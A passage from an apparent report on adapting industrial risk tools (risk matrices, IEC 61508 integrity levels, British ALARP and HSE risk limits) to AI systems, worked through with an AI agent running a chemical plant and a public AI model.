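In Case B, the developer could also count harm per request, per user, per year or per version of the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines its likelihood levels per attempt. One level runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If users made ten million attempts a year, an event at that level would happen between 100 and 1,000 times a year. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, advises companies to specify a time horizon for the likelihood scale.

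### Flaws that numbers do not cure

A matrix with agreed numbers can still mislead. Cox (2008), the best-known critic of risk matrices, found mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that the categories are coarse. On the lenient scale, a fatal accident every 900 years and one every 110 years get the same rating, though the second is about eight times as frequent.

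A matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated with an American military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. The other spills ten pounds once a week. Both probably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is a marginal or even critical one, so the first leak comes out as a medium risk and the second as a high risk. The weekly totals point the other way:

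- first leak: 1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds
- second leak: 10 pounds.

The leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel. The IEC table would produce the same reversal, because it puts frequent negligible events in class II and frequent marginal events in class I.

The rating also depends on how the analyst divides up the hazard. If the analyst had recorded the first leak as a weekly loss of 52.5 pounds, it would have received at least as high a rating as the second. Suppose that the agent in case A can cause the fatal overpressure in ten ways, each with a rate of 0.0005 a year. On the lenient scale each is "incredible", so an analyst who enters them separately gets ten negligible class IV risks, instead of the one class III risk that results from entering the overpressure as a single hazard. With a few more subdivisions, almost any hazard would be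 rated negligible. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but the example matrix does not have one.

Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random when the likely hazards are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix rates a hazard as low-risk if both values are below 0.5, medium-risk if one is above and high-risk if both are. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated medium, and its actual risk, the product of the two, is 0.065. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its actual risk is 0.14. Every medium-rated hazard in this set has a lower actual risk than every low-rated one, so a manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard would always address the smaller risk first.

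Such sets are quite common, as Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proofs, points out. A public AI model is a likely example, because it makes trivial mistakes all the time and may, very rarely, contribute to a disaster. Researchers who tested for the problem in real data about infections from blood transfusions, where the worse harms are also rarer, confirmed it but found that its practical extent was limited.

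The lack of an upper limit on severity causes a more serious error for frontier AI. Among the conditions Cox sets for a sound matrix, as Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises them, is that every risk in the highest class must be larger than every risk in the lowest. The IEC example fails this test on the lenient scale:

- An accident that kills one person and happens twice a year is "probable" and "critical", which makes it class I. It causes two deaths a year on average.
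- A disaster that kills a million people and happens once in 10,000 years is "incredible" and "catastrophic", which makes it class IV. It causes 100 deaths a year on average.

The matrix would rate the second risk negligible although it is 50 times larger. A stricter scale would only move the problem to larger disasters. This is hardly a problem for the tank and the plant. An explosion there can kill only the people nearby, so an analyst can estimate the worst case and choose the columns to fit it, but nobody has agreed on a worst case for a public model.

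### The case for matrices as a screening tool

Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He values them because they present complex information concisely and get timely results in a workshop. In another article, he responds to Cox, whose criticisms he considers valid for poorly designed matrices, and notes that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix.

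This is a fair reply to the two-by-two example above, but less so to the fuel leak example, which uses a matrix from a published military standard. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarises a review of 30 oil and gas industry papers that promoted and demonstrated the method. The reviewers concluded that some of the flaws can be corrected but others seem more problematic.

Better design does help with severity. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to span the full range of outcomes considered possible for the system. Each axis typically has three to eight bands, which may be defined in words alone or with numbers. A developer who applied the full-range rule in case B would have to extend the severity axis well past "multiple deaths".

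The defence is reasonable for screening. A team in case A may have identified 80 hazards and have time to study only ten in detail. A matrix can help it choose, and later analysis can correct ratings that were too high. The team doesn't need an agreed tolerable risk, since it is only comparing hazards with each other. It still has to use the same unit throughout, and it should check whether any low-rated hazards are parts of one that somebody split up, because nobody will look at the low-rated ones again.

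Deciding whether to run the agent, by contrast, requires the operator to compare the risk with a limit, and a mistake in that comparison exposes people to the risk. Krisper, who lists 24 problems with risk matrices, would avoid them. He recommends estimating ranges of real values, simulating the combined result many times and comparing it with the loss that the organisation is willing to bear. This method shows the uncertainty that a single matrix cell hides. However, it also needs an agreed limit, and the operator still would not know how many people will misuse a public model.

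### Risk matrices for AI systems

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, built a matrix at OpenAI for Codex, an early model that writes program code. They combined four severity categories, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with five likelihood levels, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and attached a decision to every combination:

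| Cells | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

This is more definite than the IEC example because it specifies who decides and what follows. In one worked hazard, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more bugs. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, and 2C after controls such as automatic code checks and additional training. The change from B to C moves the hazard from "stop operations" to a decision by upper management. But the published tables give no frequencies for the letters, so a reader cannot tell how much rarer the bugs would have to become. The team took its probability guide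 from an existing standard and acknowledged that quantitative data were not always available for such a new kind of model.

Another hazard was that hostile groups might use Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems. It was rated 1E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. The likelihood rating depended on a limit that later models no longer have, and Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as the model advanced. Controls such as limits on the number of requests changed the rating to 3E, but the decision table gives the same decision for both ratings.

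The definition of "catastrophic" is very broad. It includes death and "direct harm", which, according to a separate list of losses, can be emotional injury or property damage. An abusive message that harms one user and a disaster that kills thousands could therefore both be in category 1, whereas IEC suggests that even a single death would only be "critical". Classes and cells from one of these matrices therefore have no equivalent meaning in the other.

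Khlaaf used the same approach in her 2023 report, with a grid from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E and severity definitions adapted to general-purpose models. Her worked example does quantify one term, "occasional", as a likelihood between 0.001 and 0.1, or an event that "will occur several times". She places biased output that harms some groups in this band. The example does not specify whether the likelihood is per response, per user or per year. If it is per response, a service that answers a million questions a day would produce at least 1,000 such outputs daily.

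The missing unit also matters for case A, whose rate is 0.005 per year. If the matrix's bands are per year, that rate is "occasional". With a death in category 1, the risk is then rated 1C, for which the Codex rules require an immediate stop. If the bands are per hour, the same rate is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, less than a thousandth of the band's lower limit. Khlaaf thinks that determining likelihoods will take new techniques from fields as different as machine learning and social science. Her matrix is therefore a format for recording risk estimates, and each domain still has to supply the estimates and the limits.

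Other proposals have filled some of these gaps:

- *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests scores from 1 to 5 on each axis, which the assessor multiplies. Likelihood 1 could mean a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 a chance above 90%. Severity 5 could mean one death or more than $10 million in damage.
- *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) takes account of how many people a system affects, with a lowest band of 1 to 10,000 people and a highest band of more than a million.
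- *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a graded scale of deaths that begins with 0 to 10 and 11 to 100 and could reach 10 million. Each sector could define its own scale.

The first of these gives case A a score of 5 out of 25, because the yearly chance of a fatal accident at one plant is about 0.5%. For 1,000 plants, the chance of at least one fatal accident in a year is over 99%, so the score rises to 25. Krisper also explains that the numbers on such scales are only labels for ranked categories, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. For example, a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

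Multiplication is harder to justify with more factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by combining its likelihood, severity and ease of detection. Krisper objects to a similar factor in an older engineering method and asks why a hazard should be less severe just because people can detect it. Detection reduces risk when somebody can act in time, as plant operators often can, but it helps much less after a user has copied dangerous instructions.

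The second and third proposals come closer to what frontier AI needs because they make the number of victims explicit. But the human rights framework puts harm to one person and harm to 10,000 people in the same lowest band. The graded scale of deaths avoids this. It would also correct the IEC example's error of rating a million deaths as negligible, provided that each step up in severity has a lower permissible frequency. Setting those frequencies is the political part of calibration, and it still has to be done even with a longer scale.

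### A reliability engineer's matrix for the whole field

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) starts from a risk matrix that an industry has already calibrated, at least roughly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the piece in a series in which authors speak only for themselves. The author, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, reports that the highest risk the oil and gas industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year, about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Most competently run US companies would not accept risks in the matrix's two highest zones. They might tolerate a risk in the second-highest zone while they make repairs, but one in the highest zone could lead them to shut down the whole plant.

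The unprotected risk in case A is 50 times too high by this measure. Other fields set different limits. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, and the engineer notes that everyone involved knows the risk and considers the work worth it. People who live near a chemical plant have not volunteered for the risk in this way, and neither have most people whom a public AI model might harm.

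The engineer then plots AI research as a whole. He or she takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the median answer of AI experts in a 2023 survey, 5% to 10%, as its likelihood. The oil industry's matrix has no column for extinction, so the plot needs a larger matrix. The engineer concludes that a mature industry would halt at once. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit.

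The engineer concedes that the comparison mixes units, because the survey figure is a total for an entire field and the matrix covers the annual risk of individual projects. The piece also leaves out how separate risks add up. Neither problem changes the result much. A 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1% a year, ten times what the oil industry accepts for a single death. This is so far above every plausible limit that careful calibration makes no difference.

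The conclusion depends instead on the 5%, which comes from expert opinion, not a hazard analysis. The engineer considers extinction extremely likely and acknowledges that estimates vary widely. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would enter it in a different row, and the matrix cannot be used to decide who is right. The position of the limit matters again for less extreme estimates and more ordinary harms, and the figure for a refinery worker may not suit the users of a chat service.

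Frontier AI companies have mostly not used limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which varies between companies. If the baseline keeps shifting, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. A capability threshold cannot be placed in a risk matrix until someone estimates how often the capability would lead to harm and how severe that harm would be.

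### The example table in arguments about AI

The IEC's example risk matrix has played little part in published arguments about frontier AI. There seems to be no exchange in which one side proposes the matrix as a limit and the other objects that it is uncalibrated. The closest is *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from construction, aviation, nuclear power and other fields to argue that many people are too comfortable with high probabilities of human extinction. It includes the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 but not the risk matrix.

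These levels do not belong in a list of tolerable risks, because the remaining harm also depends on how often people need the safety function. A function that only just meets SIL 4, the highest level, may fail once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, that means one failure in 10,000 years on a single tank, but one failure a year across 10,000 tanks. The post's general point, that established industries demand very low probabilities of disaster, does not depend on this entry.

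Anyone who cited the matrix against a deployment would face the objection, invited by its note, that it is only an illustration. A critic could use it to place a public model in class I, while the developer used it to place the same model in class III. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the example matrix. It does not show that the deployment is safe or that a risk matrix cannot work for AI. IEC expected users to develop their own tables, and the 2010 edition includes a sample calibration for a related tool, the risk graph.

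In case A, the operator could calibrate a limit with the information already available. Suppose that the operator, the workforce and the regulator agree that the agent may cause a fatal accident at the plant no more than once in 10,000 years, counting all causes together. This specifies the consequence, the unit and how to treat multiple hazards. The rate would then have to fall by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 a year. Splitting the overpressure into ten causes would not make the limit easier to meet, because all ten share it. Accidents that could kill many people would need a stricter limit.

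The regulator might also set a limit for all 1,000 plants combined. If each plant had one fatal accident in 10,000 years, together they would have one every ten years. If the public would accept only one every 100 years, the limit for each plant would fall to one in 100,000 years, and the necessary risk reduction would rise from 50 to 500.

The developer in case B could just as easily write down a limit, such as a maximum number of deaths a year among users and third parties. But it would be difficult to show that the model meets this limit, because the developer does not know how often the model's answers contribute to a death. A limit per request would be easier to test, but it would allow the total harm to double whenever the number of requests doubled.

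## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even after they meet an agreed limit. They must add safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it gains. Suppose the operator in case A meets a limit of one fatal accident in 10,000 years, but a cheap alarm could halve the remaining risk. The operator would have to fit the alarm.

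Part 5 of IEC 61508 uses ALARP as one example of how to arrive at a tolerable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, in turn uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets the ALARP duty, as Ladkin noted in 2008.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The legal test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a man named Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary,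 an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" requires less than everything physically possible. The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

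The Edwards test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safeguard only if its benefits exceed its costs. The test requires the owner to adopt a safeguard even if its costs somewhat exceed its benefits. The owner also has the burden of proof, so doubt about the figures counts in favour of the safeguard.

ALARP has a narrower legal basis than its importance suggests. An article in the safety magazine SHP, *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. The article also reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross-disproportion test in his lead judgment in a later case, Baker. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means.

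### Three regions and their numbers

HSE made the test part of a wider framework with three regions of risk. HSE published the first version in February 1988 to compare the risks of nuclear power with others. The general version is in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which also gives figures for the boundaries:

| Region | What HSE expects | One person's risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
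| Unacceptable | No activity at this level, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable if ALARP | A proper assessment, reduction as low as reasonably practicable, and periodic review | Between the other two |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually no further action, unless reasonably practicable measures are available | Below 1 in a million |

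The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, 1 worker in 21,438 died in 1999/2000. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry uses the document widely but, as its title suggests, is critical of how industry uses it. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

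The operator in case A can use these figures to classify the agent's unprotected risk of 0.005 fatal accidents a year. If 100 people share that risk equally, each person's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, which is in the tolerable region.

However, HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. Suppose that every fatal accident kills whoever is on duty beside the reactor. Somebody who works there for 40 of the week's 168 hours has a yearly risk of

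0.005 × 40/168 ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840

This risk is above the limit for workers, so the operator would have to reduce it whatever the cost. Assessing risk for a hypothetical person also prevents an employer from lowering each worker's risk on paper by regularly replacing staff.

### How Part 5 reads the risk classes

The risk classes in Part 5's example matrix correspond to the same three regions. IEC explains them in a second table, numbered B.2 in the 1997 draft and C.2 in the 2010 edition. The wording here follows the draft:

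| Class | Interpretation | Region |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intolerable | Unacceptable |
| II | Undesirable, and tolerable only if reducing the risk is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain | Just inside the ALARP region |
| III | Tolerable if reducing the risk would cost more than it gains | The rest of the ALARP region |
| IV | Negligible | Broadly acceptable |

Classes II and III therefore have different cost tests. Suppose a safeguard costs twice as much as its benefit is worth, and nobody would call that grossly disproportionate. The operator must install it if the risk is in class II but can refuse if the risk is in class III. In case A, if a single death counts as "critical", whether the operator must install the safeguard can depend on whether it calls a rate of 0.005 a year "occasional" or "remote".

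The IEC test for class III risks is also weaker than the British one. IEC accepts a simple balance of costs and benefits at the lower end of the ALARP region, whereas HSE insists that "the disproportion must always be gross". A British operator who relied on Part 5 alone could reject a safeguard that the regulator would require.

IEC does not give numbers for the boundaries between the regions or define "grossly". Like the matrix, the ALARP example can't be used to judge a risk until somebody supplies the numbers and the definition.

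### A cost comparison for case A

Assume the risk in case A falls equally on 100 people, which puts it in the tolerable region. The operator considers adding a device, independent of the agent, that shuts the reactor down when the pressure rises. It would cost £60,000 a year, including installation and maintenance, and stop nine in ten overpressures. These figures are invented, but the method and the value of a life are HSE's.

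1. **Deaths averted.** The device prevents 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 deaths a year.
2. **Value of preventing them.** HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost. The yearly benefit is 0.0045 × £2,264,000, or about £10,200.
3. **Ratio of cost to benefit.** £60,000 divided by £10,200 is about 5.9.
4. **Disproportion factor.** The operator may refuse the device only if the ratio is above this factor.

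There is no official formula for the factor. As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors used figures from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. According to HSE, these were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the operator may refuse the device. With a factor of 10, it must install it. The other inputs matter just as much:

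| Change to the example | Cost ÷ benefit | With a factor of 3 | With a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | May refuse | Must install |
| Fatal accidents are three times as frequent | 2.0 | Must install | Must install |
| Each fatal accident kills five people | 1.2 | Must install | Must install |
| The device stops only half of the overpressures | 10.6 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Each overpressure also does £1 million of damage | 1.5 | Must install | Must install |

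The last row subtracts the operator's own savings from the cost, as HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* requires. The device prevents 0.045 overpressures a year, most of which would kill nobody but would still damage the plant. Preventing them saves £45,000 a year and leaves a net cost of £15,000, so the price of a reactor can affect the decision more than the value placed on a life.

The accident rate is the least certain input, especially for an AI agent whose behaviour may change with the next model update. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the ratio is less than three times the disproportion factor, the case for refusing a safeguard isn't compelling. In the original example, the ratio of 5.9 is only about twice the disproportion factor of 3, so the operator would need better evidence to refuse.

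HSE's examples show that how much a company should spend on preventing an accident depends heavily on how likely the accident is. In the checklist, an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year at a plant with a 25-year life. Eliminating the explosion is worth £9,283 in 2003 prices, so even with a disproportion factor of 10 the company need not spend more than about £93,000. Yet HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. With the checklist's frequency, plant life and prices, preventing those deaths would be worth about £50,000, and a factor of 10 would justify spending only £500,000. Spending £1 million is obviously proportionate only if the explosion is more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

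An operator cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice, and the analysis is not an ALARP case by itself. Within these restrictions, ALARP suits case A well. It already applies there, since HSE's board minutes (2026) confirm that employers must manage workplace risks from AI under existing law.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

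A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people could die at once. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's yearly risk is then one in a million, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. Even a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would not exceed HSE's limit for the public.

HSE uses the term societal risk for the danger of many deaths at one time. Analysts show it with a frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N *or more* people against N. The next table gives these frequencies for an invented chemical plant with three possible accidents, along with a limit for comparison.

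| Deaths (N) | Frequency of the accident that kills exactly N | F, accidents a year that kill N or more | Limit on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 200 years | 0.0057 | 0.01 |
| 10 | Once in 2,000 years | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 100 | Once in 5,000 years | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The plant stays within the limit for one death and for ten, but exceeds it for 100. If 10,000 people live nearby and share the risk of the largest accident equally, each has only a 2 in a million chance of dying in it each year. An individual limit of 1 in 10,000 would not reveal the problem.

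The limit in the table starts from one HSE criterion, that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from a political decision about the industrial site at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the site, and after improvements ministers judged its risk just tolerable.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, turned this figure into a line. On logarithmic scales the line has a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer:

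F × N = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

If the line continued to eight billion deaths, the limit for human extinction would be about 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years. That is 800,000 times stricter than a limit of one in a million a year. Neither number can simply be adopted as a limit for AI. HSE restricts its criterion to major industrial installations and doubts that it is valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. But anyone who applies HSE's limits on individual risk to frontier AI also needs a separate limit for mass deaths.

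### When severity seems infinite

The possibility of extinction also complicates the cost comparison. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want frontier AI companies to adopt the safety case methods of established industries, including risk assessment. They point out that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero gives infinite risk, so no such deployment could pass. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because it allows whoever is responsible for the risk to deploy the system once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

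If severity is infinite, ALARP does not help. Any safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe even slightly would have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to that. The developer would have to take every physically possible measure, including not deploying the model. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading of "reasonably practicable" in Edwards.

One could instead make severity finite by counting deaths. Eight billion deaths at £2,264,000 each come to about £18,000 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million is worth £18 billion a year, and one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth £18 million. Nobody has data that could distinguish these two reductions in risk, so the developer could justify almost any decision. If future generations also count, the total has no obvious upper bound. HSE's value was also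 never meant for extinction, since it comes from the costs of individual injuries.

HSE deals with extreme risks before it compares costs. It criticises pure cost-benefit tests because they set no upper limit on risk, and it holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE noted that the disproportion factor in the intolerable region would be "very high, or infinite", and that cost-benefit analysis does not apply there. ALARP works in industry partly because the upper limit has already excluded such cases. Feakins and colleagues do not propose a limit, so a developer goes straight to a cost comparison that has no usable answer.

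With a limit, the sum becomes manageable. Take an activity whose risk lies exactly on the line F × N = 0.01. Its expected deaths per year are the sum of F over every possible N:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N_max)

If the worst accident kills 1,000 people, expected deaths come to about 0.075 a year. If it kills eight billion, they rise only to about 0.23, because the line makes larger disasters rarer. Eliminating the whole risk would then be worth about £530,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend at most £5.3 million a year, which can be compared with the cost of a safeguard. However, the developer would first have to show that its model is on or below the line, and no test can demonstrate a frequency as low as once in 800 billion years.

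ALARP is still somewhat useful without a limit. When two safeguards reduce the chance of the same catastrophe, the developer can compare them without estimating its severity, because severity affects both equally. It can then choose the one that reduces the probability more for the same money. The developer can also ask the two questions that HSE put to chemical companies: what more could I do to reduce the risk, and why have I not done it? These questions help a developer find and rank improvements, but not determine whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy.

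Most ALARP decisions arguably rest on judgment rather than calculation. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows a qualitative comparison when the answer is clear, such as when a measure is very expensive and barely reduces the risk, but it expects more detailed analysis for new technology with potentially serious consequences. When the likelihood of a harm is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the harm will happen and focuses on the consequences. For an AI system that might cause human extinction, this approach would favour refusing permission.

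### Outsiders, rivals and unsettled practice

A frontier AI developer earns the profits from a model, while much of the risk falls on people who may never use it. ALARP can be criticised for letting the developer decide how much of its own money to spend on their safety. HSE's rules partly address this. The developer has to count risks to the public as well as to its own staff, and it cannot omit a safeguard on the grounds that it can't afford it. The higher disproportion factor for serious public risks also favours outsiders. But these rules protect outsiders only if someone other than the developer checks the figures. The upper limit on risk also matters because it is the only part of the framework that no profit can override. HSE's limit for the public also assumes that the risk serves the wider interest of society, which a developer cannot decide for everyone else.

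Competition can raise the cost of a safeguard. Suppose extra testing delays a new model by a month, and the model would earn £1 billion a month. If customers wait, the income is only deferred, and HSE counts little more than the interest, about £2.9 million at its rate of 3.5% a year. If customers move to a rival for good, the developer could argue that the whole £1 billion is lost. On that argument, the same testing would cost over 300 times as much and could become "grossly disproportionate" just because rivals skipped it.

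A regulator can largely remove this effect by requiring every developer to do the test, so that none loses customers by doing it. HSE speaks of a "level playing field" for employers. This is harder when a developer's rivals are in another country.

A developer might also argue that a delay would increase the danger by letting a less careful rival take the lead. By analogy with HSE's position on rail fares, this argument belongs in government policy, not in one developer's ALARP case. Higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, but HSE says a railway operator need not include this in its assessment because it does not control how people choose to travel. HSE thinks the government may properly consider such effects.

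The lack of settled good practice is harder to deal with. Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation, because the employer follows practice that HSE has already accepted as sufficient. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards that other fields use to set their safety requirements, and they call for research to address this lack.

The leading companies' practices are not enough to establish good practice for AI. HSE warns that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, so a developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals do the same. HSE also does not treat a standard as reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it, so a critic could not hold every developer to the most cautious company's policy. Where there is no established good practice, HSE's inspectors compare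 the risk with the cost of reducing it from first principles.

In case A the operator can do this, because it knows the plant and can measure how often the agent makes dangerous changes. In case B the developer must also estimate what hostile users will do. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) warn in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* that an intelligent and motivated adversary can make the real risk substantially higher than an ALARP estimate. A developer could therefore place a public model in the tolerable region and, correctly for that region, reject a safeguard as too expensive, when the actual risk is in the unacceptable region and cost cannot justify omitting the safeguard.

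## The integrity level a safeguard needs, and whether AI can show it

Once the operator in case A has an agreed limit, a single division gives the reliability that a safeguard needs:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ unprotected frequency

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function fails when the plant needs it. IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into its four safety integrity levels (SILs) and has a second scale for functions that work continuously. Fowler combines the two scales in one table:

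| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand scale is for functions in low-demand mode, which have to act at most once a year. The hourly scale is for functions that act more often or continuously. The figures on the two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, as Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100 fails about once a century, or once in a million hours, which puts it at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on both scales.

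### From a limit to a level

The operator in case A wants a device that is independent of the agent and shuts the reactor down when the pressure rises. Without it, the plant has 0.005 fatal accidents a year. The device has to act only when the agent causes an overpressure, which happens once in 20 years, so the per-demand scale applies.

| Tolerable rate of fatal accidents | Required PFD | Risk reduction | Level |
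|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.2 | 5 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.02 | 50 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.002 | 500 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in a million years | 0.0002 | 5,000 | SIL 3 |

The agent and the reactor are the same in every row, so only the change in tolerable risk moves the result from no SIL to SIL 3. Under the most lenient limit, the operator still needs a safeguard that works four times in five, but that requirement is too weak to fall within the SIL bands. If a regulator allowed one fatal accident a century across 1,000 plants, each plant would need the limit of one accident in 100,000 years.

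Fowler's definition of the PFD covers ineffective and mistaken action as well as failure to act. An AI monitor that notices the rising pressure but responds a minute too late has failed on that demand, as a dead sensor would have.

In case B, neither figure in the division exists. In a test, the developer can measure how often a filter misses harmful requests, but has no required value to compare the result with.

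### What a SIL belongs to and what it measures

A SIL belongs to a safety function, such as "close the inlet valve when the pressure exceeds the limit", and not to a system or component, according to a note in the standard that Fowler cites. Redmill considers the SIL labels that suppliers attach to their products, such as "a SIL 3 pump", misleading and dangerous, because safety depends on the application. A "SIL 2 language model" would make no more sense than a "SIL 3 pump", because the same model might judge pressure readings very reliably and camera images badly, and neither result would carry over to another plant.

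Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that software also performs only part of a safety function. It calculates a value that other equipment has to act on. Suppose the operator in case A needs a PFD of 0.002 and uses an AI model to decide when to shut down. If the sensor and the valve together fail on one demand in 1,000, they use up half of the allowance, so the model may fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

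Another common mistake is to read a SIL as a level of acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a critique of how AI companies use safety terms, presents the four levels as an example of "risk thresholds". The failure probabilities in its table match the standard's per-demand scale, and the caption correctly connects a SIL with a risk-reduction factor. But the table's "Safety" column, which gives 99% to 99.9% for SIL 2, is only one minus the PFD, which is the share of demands on which the function works.

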